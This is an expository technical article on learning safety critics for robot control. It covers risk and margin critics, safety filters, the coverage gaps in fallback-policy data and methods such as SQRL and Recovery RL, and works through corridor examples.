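# Learning safety critics from offline and fallback-policy data, and covering the actions that data leaves out

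## What a safety critic is and how it is used

A safety critic is a learned function that takes a state and an action and returns a number for how dangerous the action is, including its later consequences. The idea came from control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices through trial and error. Safety critics have mainly been used in robotics. A robot uses one controller to pursue the task and keeps a second, cautious one in reserve, and the critic's number determines when to switch to the second. Engineers fit the function, usually a neural network, to recorded experience because for many physical tasks nobody can specify in advance which movements will cause an accident. But records of careful behaviour contain few of the dangerous actions that the critic has to recognise, and collecting more of them means having accidents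 or simulating them.

### A robot arm and an open bag

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. The *state* at each moment includes where the hand is, how the bag hangs and how fast both are moving. The robot takes an *action*, here a small movement of the hand, and the scene moves to its next state. A *transition* is a record of the state, the action and the next state. The standard theory assumes that the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state, so the state has to include speeds. Whether the Skittles spill depends on whether the hand is lifting the bag gently or yanking it, which a photograph would not show.

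A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The bag robot has two policies. Its task policy, also called the nominal policy, picks actions meant to lift the bag. Its fallback policy picks only actions that keep the sweets inside. During training, the computer stores transitions in a *replay buffer* and draws batches from it, so it can use the same transition many times.

Ordinary reinforcement learning assigns a reward to each step and looks for the policy with the largest sum of rewards. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. The function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. A safety critic is a Q function that uses danger instead of reward, and the literature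 has two common ways of representing danger.

### The risk critic

A risk critic estimates the discounted probability of future failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define it by a recursion:

Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

I(s) is 1 if the state s is a failure (the sweets are on the table) and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − I(s) sets the rest of the formula to zero once failure has happened, so that one accident cannot count twice. The state s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that a specified policy takes there, and E averages over the randomness in both. An action's risk is therefore 1 if failure has already happened, and otherwise it is the risk one step later, slightly discounted.

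Suppose a robot moves left or right along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, where cell 5 is a drop. A wall blocks any step left from cell 1, so the robot stays there. Let γ be 0.9 and let Q be 1 in the drop. A step right from cell 4 leads into the drop, so its risk is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, and its risk depends on the policy that chooses a′. If that policy always steps right, the robot continues into the drop and the risk is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it is a fallback policy that always steps left, the robot backs away from the drop and the risk is 0. Anyone interpreting a risk critic's output therefore has to know which of these two risks it estimates.

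Training applies the recursion to transitions from the replay buffer. For each transition, the computer calculates the recursion's right-hand side with the current critic, then adjusts the network so that Q(s,a) moves toward the result. This result is called the *next-action target* because it depends on the critic's value for a next action at the next state. Over many batches, these updates spread information about a failure backward one step at a time, from the drop to cell 4 and then to cell 3.

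### The margin critic

A margin critic estimates how close to failure the robot will come at the worst moment ahead. It needs a function l(s), the distance to failure in state s, which is positive outside the failure region and negative inside it. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, give the recursion as:

Q(s,a) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), max over a′ of E[Q(s′,a′)]}

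The minimum takes the smaller of the current distance and the worst distance still to come, so one near miss anywhere ahead lowers the score, however safe the rest of the path is. The maximum over a′ assumes that the robot takes the safest available action from the next step on. Trying every action is impossible because a hand can move in infinitely many ways, so the fallback policy, which is trained alongside the critic, supplies a′. The first term adds a small share of the current distance. As γ approaches 1, that term vanishes and Q becomes the smallest future distance.

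In the corridor, let l be the number of steps to the drop, so l is 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the first four cells, and let l be −1 in the drop. With γ = 0.9, a step right from cell 4 scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. A step right from cell 3 scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, close to the true smallest distance of 1.

A high value means danger for a risk critic and safety for a margin critic. A threshold rule copied from one to the other without reversing the inequality would therefore block safe actions and allow dangerous ones. Risk lies between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold, while a margin has the units of l and a natural threshold at zero.

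They also need different labels. A risk critic needs only a yes or no for each state, while a margin critic needs a distance, which is easy to supply for a car and an obstacle but hard for a bag of sweets. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy had people label images as spilled or not spilled, then trained a classifier whose sign serves as l. Such a classifier tends to jump from one extreme to the other at the boundary, so the critic cannot tell a slightly risky movement from a very risky one. Nakamura and colleagues kept the yes-or-no labels but added a penalty on steep changes in l. In a simulated driving task, this reduced the largest jump in l within a single step from 1.2 to 0.17 on average.

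### Why a failure detector is not enough

A camera that recognises spilled sweets can't prevent the spill, because it detects the sweets only once they are on the table. The problem is hard because failure can become certain well before it becomes visible. Nakamura and colleagues point out that once the arm has yanked the bottom of the bag up too fast, neither slowing down nor tilting the bag will keep the sweets in, although they are all still inside. They therefore distinguish the failure set, which contains the states where the spill has happened, from the larger unsafe set, which also contains every state from which no action can prevent it. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives the more obvious example of a car one metre from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

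An older example is the simplified gas turbine simulator in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008). The turbine's combustion chamber hums, and too much humming damages it. At each step the humming multiplies by twice the new fuel level, and the controller can cut the fuel by at most 0.05. If the fuel level starts at 0.9 and the controller cuts it as fast as possible, the humming still multiplies by 1.7, then 1.6, then 1.5 and so on. It grows almost tenfold before the fuel reaches 0.5 and the growth stops. The humming at the start might look acceptable. Hans and colleagues note that many states of this simulator seem safe by the current reward even though damage can no longer be avoided.

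The corridor needs one change to show the same thing. Suppose cell 4 slopes so steeply that the robot slides into the drop whichever way it steps. A detector still reports nothing wrong in cell 4, and the distance l there is still 1. The critics' scores do change, here with γ = 0.9 and a fallback policy that always steps left:

| Step | Risk, level floor | Margin, level floor | Risk, cell 4 slopes | Margin, cell 4 slopes |
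|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left from cell 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Right from cell 3 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.81 | −0.52 |
| Left from cell 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| Right from cell 4 | 0.90 | −0.80 | 0.90 | −0.80 |

The second row is the most important. On the sloping floor, the last moment to act is in cell 3, two cells from the drop, but a classifier for present failure would accept a step right there. Srinivasan and colleagues give this reason for using a recursion over time. Plain supervised learning could reproduce the failure label of a single step, but the probability of failing later depends on the steps in between.

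### What the discount buys and costs

Both recursions contain a discount, even though a spill in ten seconds matters as much as one now. The discount ensures that they have a single solution. In cell 1 of the corridor, a fallback policy that steps left stays in cell 1, so without a discount the risk recursion there is Q = Q, which any number satisfies. With γ = 0.9 it becomes Q = 0.9 Q, which only zero satisfies. More generally, a discount below 1 makes each round of updates shrink the gap between any two candidate critics (a contraction), so repeated updates converge to a single answer. Castellano and colleagues show that an undiscounted critic with only two values, safe and unsafe, has several consistent solutions, including the useless one that labels every action in every state unsafe.

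Discounting makes the critic less accurate. When γ is lowered to 0.6 in the sloping corridor, the fatal step right from cell 3 has a risk of 0.36, which would pass a threshold of one half, and a margin of +0.68, which is on the safe side of zero. The failure is two steps ahead, and the discount reduces its effect on both scores. This is a missed danger, a dangerous action that the critic scores as safe, and it occurs even with no data missing. A discount closer to 1 makes the error smaller, and designers usually add a stricter threshold as well. Castellano and colleagues object that a stricter threshold limits exploration and still does not guarantee that the robot can avoid failure forever. They instead drop the discount and train a two-valued critic that starts from states already known to be safe. Their theory covers only deterministic systems with a finite list of actions, and their evidence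 is a preliminary test on a simulated pendulum.

### Origins

The risk critic is based on a definition of risk that Peter Geibel introduced in 2001 and that Geibel and Wysotzki adopted in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005). They defined risk as the probability of entering an error state, whereas most earlier work in reinforcement learning had used the variance of the return or its worst outcomes. Their motivating case was a chemical plant that might explode. A large penalty for explosions would generally keep a policy away from them, but the operator would not know how probable an explosion was, and Geibel and Wysotzki thought it wrong to measure human lives and the plant's yield on the same scale. They therefore used a separate, undiscounted Q function for risk and looked for the policy with the best return whose risk stayed under a threshold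 chosen by the user. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) criticizes this method because the learner must repeatedly visit error states, such as helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies, before it can estimate their risk.

Hans and colleagues, who worked on industrial plants at Siemens, wanted to explore without ever causing damage. Their safety function estimates the lowest future reward if the controller takes a given action and then hands over to a backup policy. They also wrote down a recursion that replaces the usual sum of rewards with a minimum, which is already the form of the margin critic. One of their experiments shows how much such a function depends on the backup policy. When they learned that policy from a teacher's record of only 324 transitions, it was less safe than it could have been. As a result, the safety function raised false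 alarms by scoring safe actions as dangerous, so the system rejected actions earlier than necessary and explored a smaller area.

Control engineers had meanwhile been computing the margin exactly for decades using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which finds, for every state, the largest minimum distance to failure that any sequence of controls can secure. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the state. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) introduced the discounted form, which ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. They checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions and learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems of up to 18 dimensions. Both bag-robot papers build on this formula. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability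 and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the approach with scaling to higher dimensions but criticizes it for introducing the discount ad hoc.

### Three safety filters

A critic affects what the robot does only through a safety filter. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into a fallback policy, a monitor that tests the proposed action, and a scheme for overriding that action. The robot stays safe if it starts in a region where the fallback policy can keep it safe indefinitely and the filter overrides every action that fails a correct monitor. A learned critic is only an approximate monitor, so safety depends heavily on which actions the filter uses it to evaluate.

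The simplest filter switches between the task policy and the fallback policy. At each step, it evaluates the critic once, at the task policy's action, and executes that action if the score is good enough. Otherwise, it hands control to the fallback policy. A variant in the first bag-robot paper checks only the state's value, which is the critic's score for the fallback policy's action there, the best the robot could still do. It lets the task policy continue while that value is positive. Because the variant never evaluates the critic at the action about to be executed, it can intervene one step too late. On the level floor of the corridor, for example, cell 4 has a value of 1, so the variant lets the task policy continue, and a task policy that always steps right walks off the edge. A threshold somewhat above 1 would bring in the fallback policy in time.

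The advantage of switching is that it leaves the task policy alone for as long as possible. But Wang and colleagues note that when the task policy keeps pushing toward the boundary, control passes back and forth and the motion becomes erratic. On the bag task, the switching filter prevented spills but in many trials also stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

Srinivasan and colleagues resample instead. Their filter draws many actions from the task policy, discards those whose risk exceeds a threshold, and picks one of the rest, with a preference for those more probable under the task policy. It needs no separate fallback policy. If every sampled action exceeds the threshold, the filter takes the one with the lowest risk, which in their experiments usually meant steadying the robot and earning little reward for the rest of the episode. The filter evaluates the critic many times per step,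 always on actions that the task policy might plausibly have taken. If the task policy nearly always proposes the same movement, the filter has little to choose from, however good the critic is.

The filter with the most demanding appetite looks for the action nearest to the proposed one that still passes. Control engineers know it as the control barrier function form, after the functions that play the critic's part in the classical version. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues write the test for a margin critic as

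Q(s,a) − ε ≥ α (Q(s, a_fallback) − ε)

where a_fallback is the fallback policy's action, ε is a small allowance for errors in the critic, and α lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side starts from the safest available score and sets how much of it the robot may give up in one step. If the fallback action scores 1.00 and ε is 0.05, then α = 0.85 requires a score of at least 0.86. With α = 0 the requirement falls to 0.05, and the filter interferes only at the edge of the safe region, much as a switch does. Larger values make it interfere earlier and more gently, so that it can, for instance, slide the bag along the table where the task policy wanted to pull it up diagonally.

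To find the nearest passing action, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues sample candidates from a mixture of the task and fallback policies, keep those that pass, and choose the one closest to the task policy's proposal. If none pass, they use the fallback policy. Because the critic takes the action as an input, the filter can score candidates directly, without running each one through a world model (a learned predictor of the next state). It scores 7,600 candidates in about ten milliseconds, whereas the world-model approach ran out of memory at 50. Many of these candidates are movements that the fallback policy would never make, so a critic trained only on the fallback policy's own behaviour has to extrapolate to score them.

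## What a fallback policy's data cannot show

A critic trained only on a fallback policy's records can fit all of them and still score a fatal action as safe. We can see this in the corridor by adding a task and one more action. The cells now run from 0 to 4, cell 4 is the drop, and the robot can step back, stay or step forward. The task gives a reward at cell 3, next to the drop, so a useful task policy has to go there and stay. The fallback policy always steps back, and at cell 0 the wall stops it.

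With γ = 0.9 as before, the step into the drop, which is now the forward action from cell 3, still has a true risk of 0.9. Every other action in cells 0 to 3 has a risk of 0 when the fallback policy takes over afterwards. One of the twelve state-action pairs is therefore dangerous.

Suppose engineers place the robot in each of the cells 0 to 3 and let the fallback policy drive, as many times as they like. The replay buffer then holds only four different transitions: back from 3 to 2, from 2 to 1, from 1 to 0, and back against the wall at 0. None of them ends in failure. A critic that outputs 0 for every state and action has exactly zero training error on this data, because its next-action target is 0.9 × 0 = 0 on all four transitions. It also scores the step forward from cell 3 as 0, so a filter with any threshold above 0 would let the robot walk off the edge. Testing the critic on fresh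 fallback data would not expose the mistake, because that data would contain the same four transitions.

### Two corridors with identical records

Recording for longer does not help. A second corridor could differ from the first only in having solid floor at cell 4, so that no action in it is dangerous. Because the fallback policy never enters cell 4, both corridors would produce the same four transitions in the same proportions, however long the engineers record. A learning algorithm would therefore return the same critic for both corridors, or the same distribution of critics if training involves randomness.

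Let q be that critic's score for the step forward from cell 3. The score is wrong by 0.9 − q in the corridor with the drop and by q in the corridor with the floor. The two errors add up to 0.9, so at least one of them is 0.45 or more. With a threshold of one half, the filter either passes the fatal step in the first corridor or blocks a harmless one in the second. This holds for any network and any amount of training.

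Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove that in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, the records suffice to evaluate a policy exactly, for every possible reward function, if and only if the policy reaches only state-action pairs that appear in them. One record of each pair is then enough, but an environment with random outcomes may require infinitely many.

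### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the training data contains the state-action pairs on which the filter will consult the critic. The crudest measure is support, which asks only whether a pair occurs in the data at all. The density ratio also counts how often. If μ(s,a) is a pair's share of the records and ν(s,a) its share of the queries, the ratio is ν(s,a)/μ(s,a), and its largest value is the *concentrability coefficient*:

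C = max over (s,a) of ν(s,a) / μ(s,a)

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, count 0/0 as 0 and any positive number divided by 0 as infinity. One queried pair without a record is therefore enough to make C infinite. They use the coefficient to carry an error measured on the data over to the queries:

mean squared error on the queries ≤ C × mean squared error on the records

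Suppose that the step forward from cell 3 makes up 1% of the records and 30% of the queries, and that no other pair has a higher ratio of query share to record share. Then C is 30. A critic that scores this step as 0 and gets everything else right has a mean squared error of only 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.0081 on the records. Its error on the queries is 0.243, exactly 30 times as much. With fallback data alone, C is infinite, so the inequality gives no finite bound on the error on the queries.

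During training, however, we can measure only the mismatch between the critic and its next-action target, not the critic's distance from the true risk. Jiang and Xie bound the error in a policy's estimated average value by √C/(1 − γ) times the typical mismatch on the data, where C now compares the data with everything the policy goes on to do. At γ = 0.9, dividing by 1 − γ makes the bound ten times larger. The mismatch shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so if C is four times as large, keeping the same bound takes four times as many records. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) finds the same proportional growth in records for the harder problem of learning a near-optimal policy.

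For the critic to be accurate on particular queries, the data also has to cover what follows them. A score for stepping forward from cell 2 depends on that step, the step back from cell 3, and the rest of the retreat to the wall. Unlike older methods that reweight entire recorded runs, the recursion can combine these pieces from different runs. In an example from Jiang and Xie, there is one state with two actions, and the recording policy picks between them at random. After twenty steps, only about one in a million recorded runs matches a policy that always takes the first action, although C is just 2.

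The coefficient also depends on which policy's actions the critic has to judge. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) defines it separately for each policy and distinguishes this from the far more demanding maximum over all policies. For fallback data, the coefficient is 1, the ideal value, for the fallback policy itself and infinite for a task policy that steps forward.

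Much of offline reinforcement learning can tolerate such gaps in the data. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) describes a choice between a good action with many records and a bad one with few. Finding a good policy is easy there, even though the maximum over all policies may be enormous. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the data comes from an optimal policy, imitating that policy may be enough. The gaps are a bigger problem for a safety filter because it has to judge the bad action. A robot that imitated its fallback policy would be perfectly safe in the corridor but would never earn any reward at cell 3.

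*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes coverage in offline learning as "inherited, not constructed". The optimal policy's coefficient also cannot be calculated exactly from data, because that policy is unknown. Designers of a safety filter have a small advantage because they usually have the task policy. They can run it on recorded states without executing the actions it proposes, and check how many of those actions are close to a recorded one. This check does not cover states that only the task policy would reach.

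Adding random actions to the recording policy gives every reachable state-action pair some chance of appearing, but that chance can be tiny. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies tasks with S states, A actions and runs of H steps. Even with the best recording policy chosen in advance, the number of runs needed to find a near-optimal policy can grow in proportion to A raised to the smaller of S − 1 and H. For three actions, twenty states and runs of at least nineteen steps, that factor is over a billion. This is a worst case, and many robots face easier tasks, but it means that adding noise does not solve the problem in general.

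### What can tell the corridors apart

Only information from outside the fallback policy's records can distinguish the corridor with the drop from the one with the floor. The most direct source is a record of a fall. One is enough in the corridor, because stepping forward from cell 3 always has the same result. More records are needed where outcomes vary. If an action fails one time in twenty, ten records of it will contain no failure about 60% of the time. Using such records assumes that the accidents were acceptable to somebody and that they happened under conditions like those the robot will meet. Srinivasan and colleagues make a similar assumption in their safety proof, which requires the earlier data to cover every state and action met later.

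A model of the robot's movements can replace many records. If the engineers know which cell each action leads to, the recursion gives a risk of 0 for seven of the eight unrecorded pairs, because each leads to a cell from which the fallback policy has been recorded retreating. It can't give a risk for the eighth, the step forward from cell 3, because no record describes the cell where the robot lands. A simulator would supply that risk too, provided its builder put the drop in the right place. A world model trained on the same fallback records would not, because it would be identical for both corridors.

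Labels can also supply prior knowledge. If the robot carries a sensor that measures the distance to the drop, the readings differ between the two corridors even while the robot backs away, so the records are no longer identical. A margin critic trained on true distances therefore has information that yes-or-no labels lack. But someone must be able to measure those distances, which was the difficulty with the bag of sweets. A cruder form of prior knowledge is the rule that every unrecorded action is dangerous. This rule correctly blocks the step over the drop, but it also blocks the harmless step in the other corridor.

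Finally, a designer can assume that similar actions have similar risks. Suppose the risk of a spill were a weighted sum of the hand's speed and the bag's tilt. Records of fast level movements and slow tilted ones would then determine the risk of a fast tilted movement, even if no record contained one. Jiang and Xie show that with such a structure the data has to cover only the directions in which the features vary, and this weaker coverage can be adequate even when the density ratio is infinite. If spills come from speed and tilt in combination, the prediction will be too low, and the training error will not reveal the mistake. Smoothness is an especially poor assumption in the corridor. The recorded step back from cell 3 has a risk of 0, so a smooth critic would score staying and stepping forward near 0 as well, but the true risk is 0 for staying and 0.9 for stepping forward.

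### Three gaps in the data

Fallback data may lack dangerous actions, task-relevant actions, or states that only the task policy reaches. Extra data can close one of these gaps and leave another open, as the corridor shows:

| Records | Dangerous action: forward at cell 3 | Task actions: forward at cells 0 to 2, stay at cell 3 | Task state: cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback from cells 0 to 3 | missing | missing | present |
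| The same, plus one fall from cell 3 | present | missing | present |
| Careful task runs to cell 3, then fallback | missing | present | present |
| Every action at cells 0 and 1, then fallback | missing | partly present | missing |

Adding only failures to the data can make a filter too cautious. In the second row, the critic's training data includes the drop but not staying at cell 3, the action that earns the reward. A network that interpolated halfway between the risks of stepping back and stepping forward would give staying a risk of 0.45. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter would block this safe action and keep the robot from its task.

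Careful task runs have the opposite effect. From them, the critic learns that the whole route to cell 3 is safe, but it learns nothing more about the drop. This is more dangerous, because the robot now performs well and spends its time one step from the edge. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the bag robot's difficulty mainly to the task actions, since its fallback policy may never grasp the bag.

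The runs in the last row record all three actions in two cells, but the robot never gets beyond cell 2. Once a task policy takes it to cell 3, even the score for the step back that the fallback policy would take is a guess. A switching filter that checks only the state's value depends on that score.

### How the critic fills the gaps

Suppose first that the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. Training never changes the entry for a pair that is missing from the data. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that ordinary Q-learning on a fixed dataset gives the correct answer for a substitute environment, in which every missing pair ends the run with a reward equal to its initial entry. A risk table that starts at 0 will therefore always show stepping off the edge as safe, and one that starts at 1 will always show staying at cell 3 as fatal.

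A neural network computes every score from the same weights instead of storing each one separately, so each update on a recorded pair also shifts the scores of unrecorded ones. *For SALE* (2023) describes the value of a pair outside the dataset as effectively a guess. The guess may be good when the data contains a similar action, but *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) warns that it can also be arbitrary, and that networks are more prone to such errors when data is scarce. Whether two actions count as similar depends on how the network represents them. *For SALE* reports that using many more dimensions to represent the action leads to extrapolation errors, because unseen actions can then look much less like the recorded ones.

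A critic's estimate can be poor even for a state-action pair that appears in the data. Training averages the error over the dataset, so common pairs influence the critic's parameters more than rare ones, even if the policy being evaluated visits the rare ones more often. Fujimoto and colleagues count this mismatch as a cause of error separate from missing data. Giving more weight to the pairs the policy visits often can help, but only if those pairs are in the data.

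Training can also fail even with abundant data. The targets come from the critic itself, so they change from round to round, and a family of functions that contains the correct final critic may be unable to represent the targets along the way. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which training diverges despite infinite data, perfect fitting at every round, and a one-parameter family that contains the correct critic. A larger network may not fix this, because adding functions to the family also adds targets that it has to represent.

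### How the actor exploits the errors

So far the fallback policy has been a fixed rule whose action at the next state was always in the data, so a bad guess about an unrecorded action didn't affect the scores of other actions. A fallback policy that learns alongside the critic, as the bag robot's does, is called an *actor*. Training moves it toward whichever action the critic scores as safest. If the critic wrongly scores an unrecorded action as very safe, the actor will tend to learn to choose that action.

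This can happen even if the critic is unbiased. If two actions both have a true margin of 0, and the critic independently overestimates or underestimates each by 1 with equal probability, its errors average to zero. But the higher of the two scores is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. With ten such actions, the average rises to almost 1. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives this overestimate from Jensen's inequality and notes that the errors may vary far more for actions that are poorly represented in the data.

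Rarely recorded actions can look best by luck in the same way. In an example by Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best action always gives a reward of one half, while each inferior action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. An inferior action tried once has a one in four chance of looking better than the best action. With ten inferior actions, each tried once, the chance that at least one looks better is 94%. The researchers prove that picking the action with the highest average recorded reward can remain a poor choice even when the best action makes up more than nine tenths of the data.

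The actor's choice then enters the next-action target. In the corridor with the slope, the robot slides from cell 3 into the drop whatever it does, so all three actions there have a true risk of 0.9. Suppose the data contains a step forward from cell 2 and a step back from cell 3 that ended in the drop, but no example of staying at cell 3, and the network estimates the risk of staying as 0.2. If the actor chooses to stay, the target for the step forward from cell 2 becomes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, when it should be 0.81. Training then teaches the critic to score that step as safe, even though the step is in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same mechanism for rewards, in which maximisation selects the overestimated action and the recursion passes the error back to earlier states.

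If the robot were still collecting data, it would try staying in cell 3, and the result would correct its optimistic guess. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that such optimism can even help a learner explore. But correcting a safety critic's guess this way requires an accident, and a critic trained only on offline data never gets the correction.

They trained DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on fixed datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One dataset held a million transitions from an already trained expert, the closest analogue to data from a competent fallback policy. The new actor soon began to take actions that the expert would not have taken, the critic's values diverged, and the actor failed to learn. In another test, two agents used the same algorithm and the same growing dataset, but only one of them chose the actions that went into it. The other did markedly worse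 in every trial. These agents were trained for reward rather than safety, and a risk critic with outputs confined between 0 and 1 could not diverge in the same way. But it could still assign a risk near 0 to a fatal action, and an actor searching for low-risk actions would find that kind of error.

A filter that searches among actions repeats the selection while the robot is running. Suppose all 7,600 candidates in one step of the bag robot's filter were dangerous and the critic mistakenly passed one in a thousand. Seven or eight would get through on average, and the filter would execute the one closest to the task policy's proposal instead of handing control to the fallback policy. A switching filter with the same error rate evaluates only one action, so it would make this mistake in about one in a thousand such steps. Real errors cluster among similar actions, so the actual numbers are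 hard to predict, but a wider search gives the filter more chances to find a dangerous action that the critic passes.

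## Learning from failures collected in advance

A safety critic can learn which actions are dangerous from recorded failures, but the policies that fail are reckless ones. As Srinivasan and colleagues describe, the critic needs varied data that includes failures. This becomes a problem if its next-action target assumes that the recklessness in the data will continue. The critic then assigns a high risk even to a careful action, because a careless one followed it in the data, and the filter blocks safe actions.

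### Choosing the next action

Suppose the engineers add some reckless runs to the corridor's fallback records. In these runs, the robot always steps forward, from cell 0 into the drop at cell 4. The engineers can compute the next-action target using the next action from either the reckless runs or the fallback policy, and as before, the risk of a step depends on that choice. The table also includes a policy that steps forward or back with equal probability, because a replay buffer often mixes the two kinds of behaviour.

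| Source of the next action | Forward from cell 0 | Forward from cell 1 | Forward from cell 2 | Forward from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forward | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Forward or back at random | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| Fallback policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the next action comes from the always-forward runs, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks every step forward, so the robot never leaves cell 0. If it comes from the fallback policy, the filter blocks only the step into the drop. The random mixture gives lower risks than the always-forward runs, but the filter still blocks the step from cell 2, so the robot never reaches the reward at cell 3. The mixture also gives the retreat from cell 3 a risk of 0.38, although a robot that retreats and then lets the fallback policy continue is in no danger.

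Each of these numbers is correct for a different assumed behaviour, so which one to use depends on what the robot will do next. With a switching filter, the fallback policy takes over as soon as the task policy proposes an action that is too dangerous, so the risks computed with the fallback policy apply.

But computing them takes both kinds of data. The target for the step forward from cell 2 is 0.9 times the critic's score for stepping back from cell 3. The fallback records contain that step back but no fall. The reckless runs don't contain the step back, so with those runs alone its score would be a guess.

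### Practising where failures do little harm

SQRL, a method by Srinivasan and colleagues, divides training into two phases. The first takes place in a practice environment where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator, or with a slow-moving robot or a person standing by. The robot learns an easier version of its task there with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards a policy for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. The variety makes the robot fail in different ways, and each failure ends the run.

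The robot periodically performs a few runs with the filter on and stores them in a small separate buffer for training the critic. During these runs, the filter draws candidate actions and picks ones whose risk is just under the threshold. These actions test the critic near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a wrong score changes what the robot does. On a simulated quadruped, training the critic on fresh runs led to fewer falls on average during practice and more reward afterwards.

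In the second phase, the robot learns the real task, and every action passes through the filter. A penalty also trains the task policy to propose actions with acceptable risk, so the filter rejects fewer of them. The engineers have to choose the threshold and the discount during practice, because testing values on the real task could cause the accidents they want to prevent.

To escape the dilemma, Srinivasan and colleagues define the risk for the filtered policy, which is the task policy without the actions that the critic rejects. In the corridor, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep a task policy that picks among its three actions at random from ever stepping forward from cell 3. Every other action then has a risk of 0, as if the fallback policy had taken over. But the definition is circular, because the critic estimates the risk of a policy that it helps determine. Early in training,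 the critic scored most actions as likely to fail, so the filter rejected most of the safe ones too. The researchers therefore took the target's next action from the unfiltered policy, according to an appendix, so their experiments do not test the definition in their theory.

A low discount, 0.7 by default, probably made up for some of this. In the corridor, it would reduce the risks of the always-forward policy to 0.24, 0.34, 0.49 and 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block only the last step, even though the target is still calculated as if later actions were reckless. But a low discount also makes distant failures look less risky. A certain failure seven steps ahead has a risk of only 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08, which is below the default threshold of 0.1.

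They prove that every policy the robot tries in the second phase has a discounted failure probability below the threshold. They make four assumptions for the proof but not for the experiments. The first is the coverage requirement mentioned earlier. The second is that the critic is exact for every state-action pair in its experience. The third is that any action that can lead straight to failure does so with a probability above the threshold. This excludes rare accidents, so at a threshold of 0.1, no action can have a 5% chance of immediate failure. The fourth is that in every state where failure has not yet happened, some action has a chance of leading to another such state. This excludes cases like the yanked bag of sweets, because a robot that can no longer avoid failure eventually reaches a state where every action leads straight to it.

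The experiments, from 2020, were all in simulation. In the navigation task, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal either by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a long way round. With SQRL, the agent fell into the lava in only 1% of runs while learning. Lowering the threshold also made the agent more cautious, as it crossed the bridge at 0.2 but took the long way at 0.05.

The quadruped practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. With SQRL it fell in about 5% of the runs, and with plain SAC, which has no safety critic, it fell about three times as often. In the hardest task, a five-fingered hand practised turning a cube by a quarter turn and then had to turn it 50% further. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any of the other methods tested, but it became better at the task with plain SAC. Srinivasan and colleagues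 attribute this difference in performance to SQRL's filter sometimes being too cautious.

These failure rates cover only the second phase. They exclude failures during the practice phase, which lasted half a million steps for the quadruped and a million for the hand. The trade-off is good if practice happens in a simulator that resembles the real task, but much worse if a real hand has to drop real objects.

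### Demonstrating failures on purpose

A more direct way to obtain failures is to cause them under supervision. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) wrote simple controllers to do this. In their navigation tasks, the controller placed the robot at a random position and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where a gripper must pull a red block from among others, the controller guided the gripper toward the block and added noise once it was close, which toppled blocks. Of the 20,000 transitions recorded for this task, 363 contained a violation. For a physical robot, the researchers recorded 6,000 transitions, 649 with a violation.

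Such demonstrations don't have to show any of the task, so they are easy to produce. However, like the record of a single fall in the corridor, they may not cover the task actions.

Before the robot starts on its task, Recovery RL trains a risk critic and a recovery policy on the demonstrations. The recovery policy is a fallback policy that learns to choose the lowest-risk actions. One version adjusts its action directly to lower the critic's score. Another uses a learned model of the robot's movements to plan several steps ahead. While the robot learns the task, a switching filter selects either the task policy or the recovery policy.

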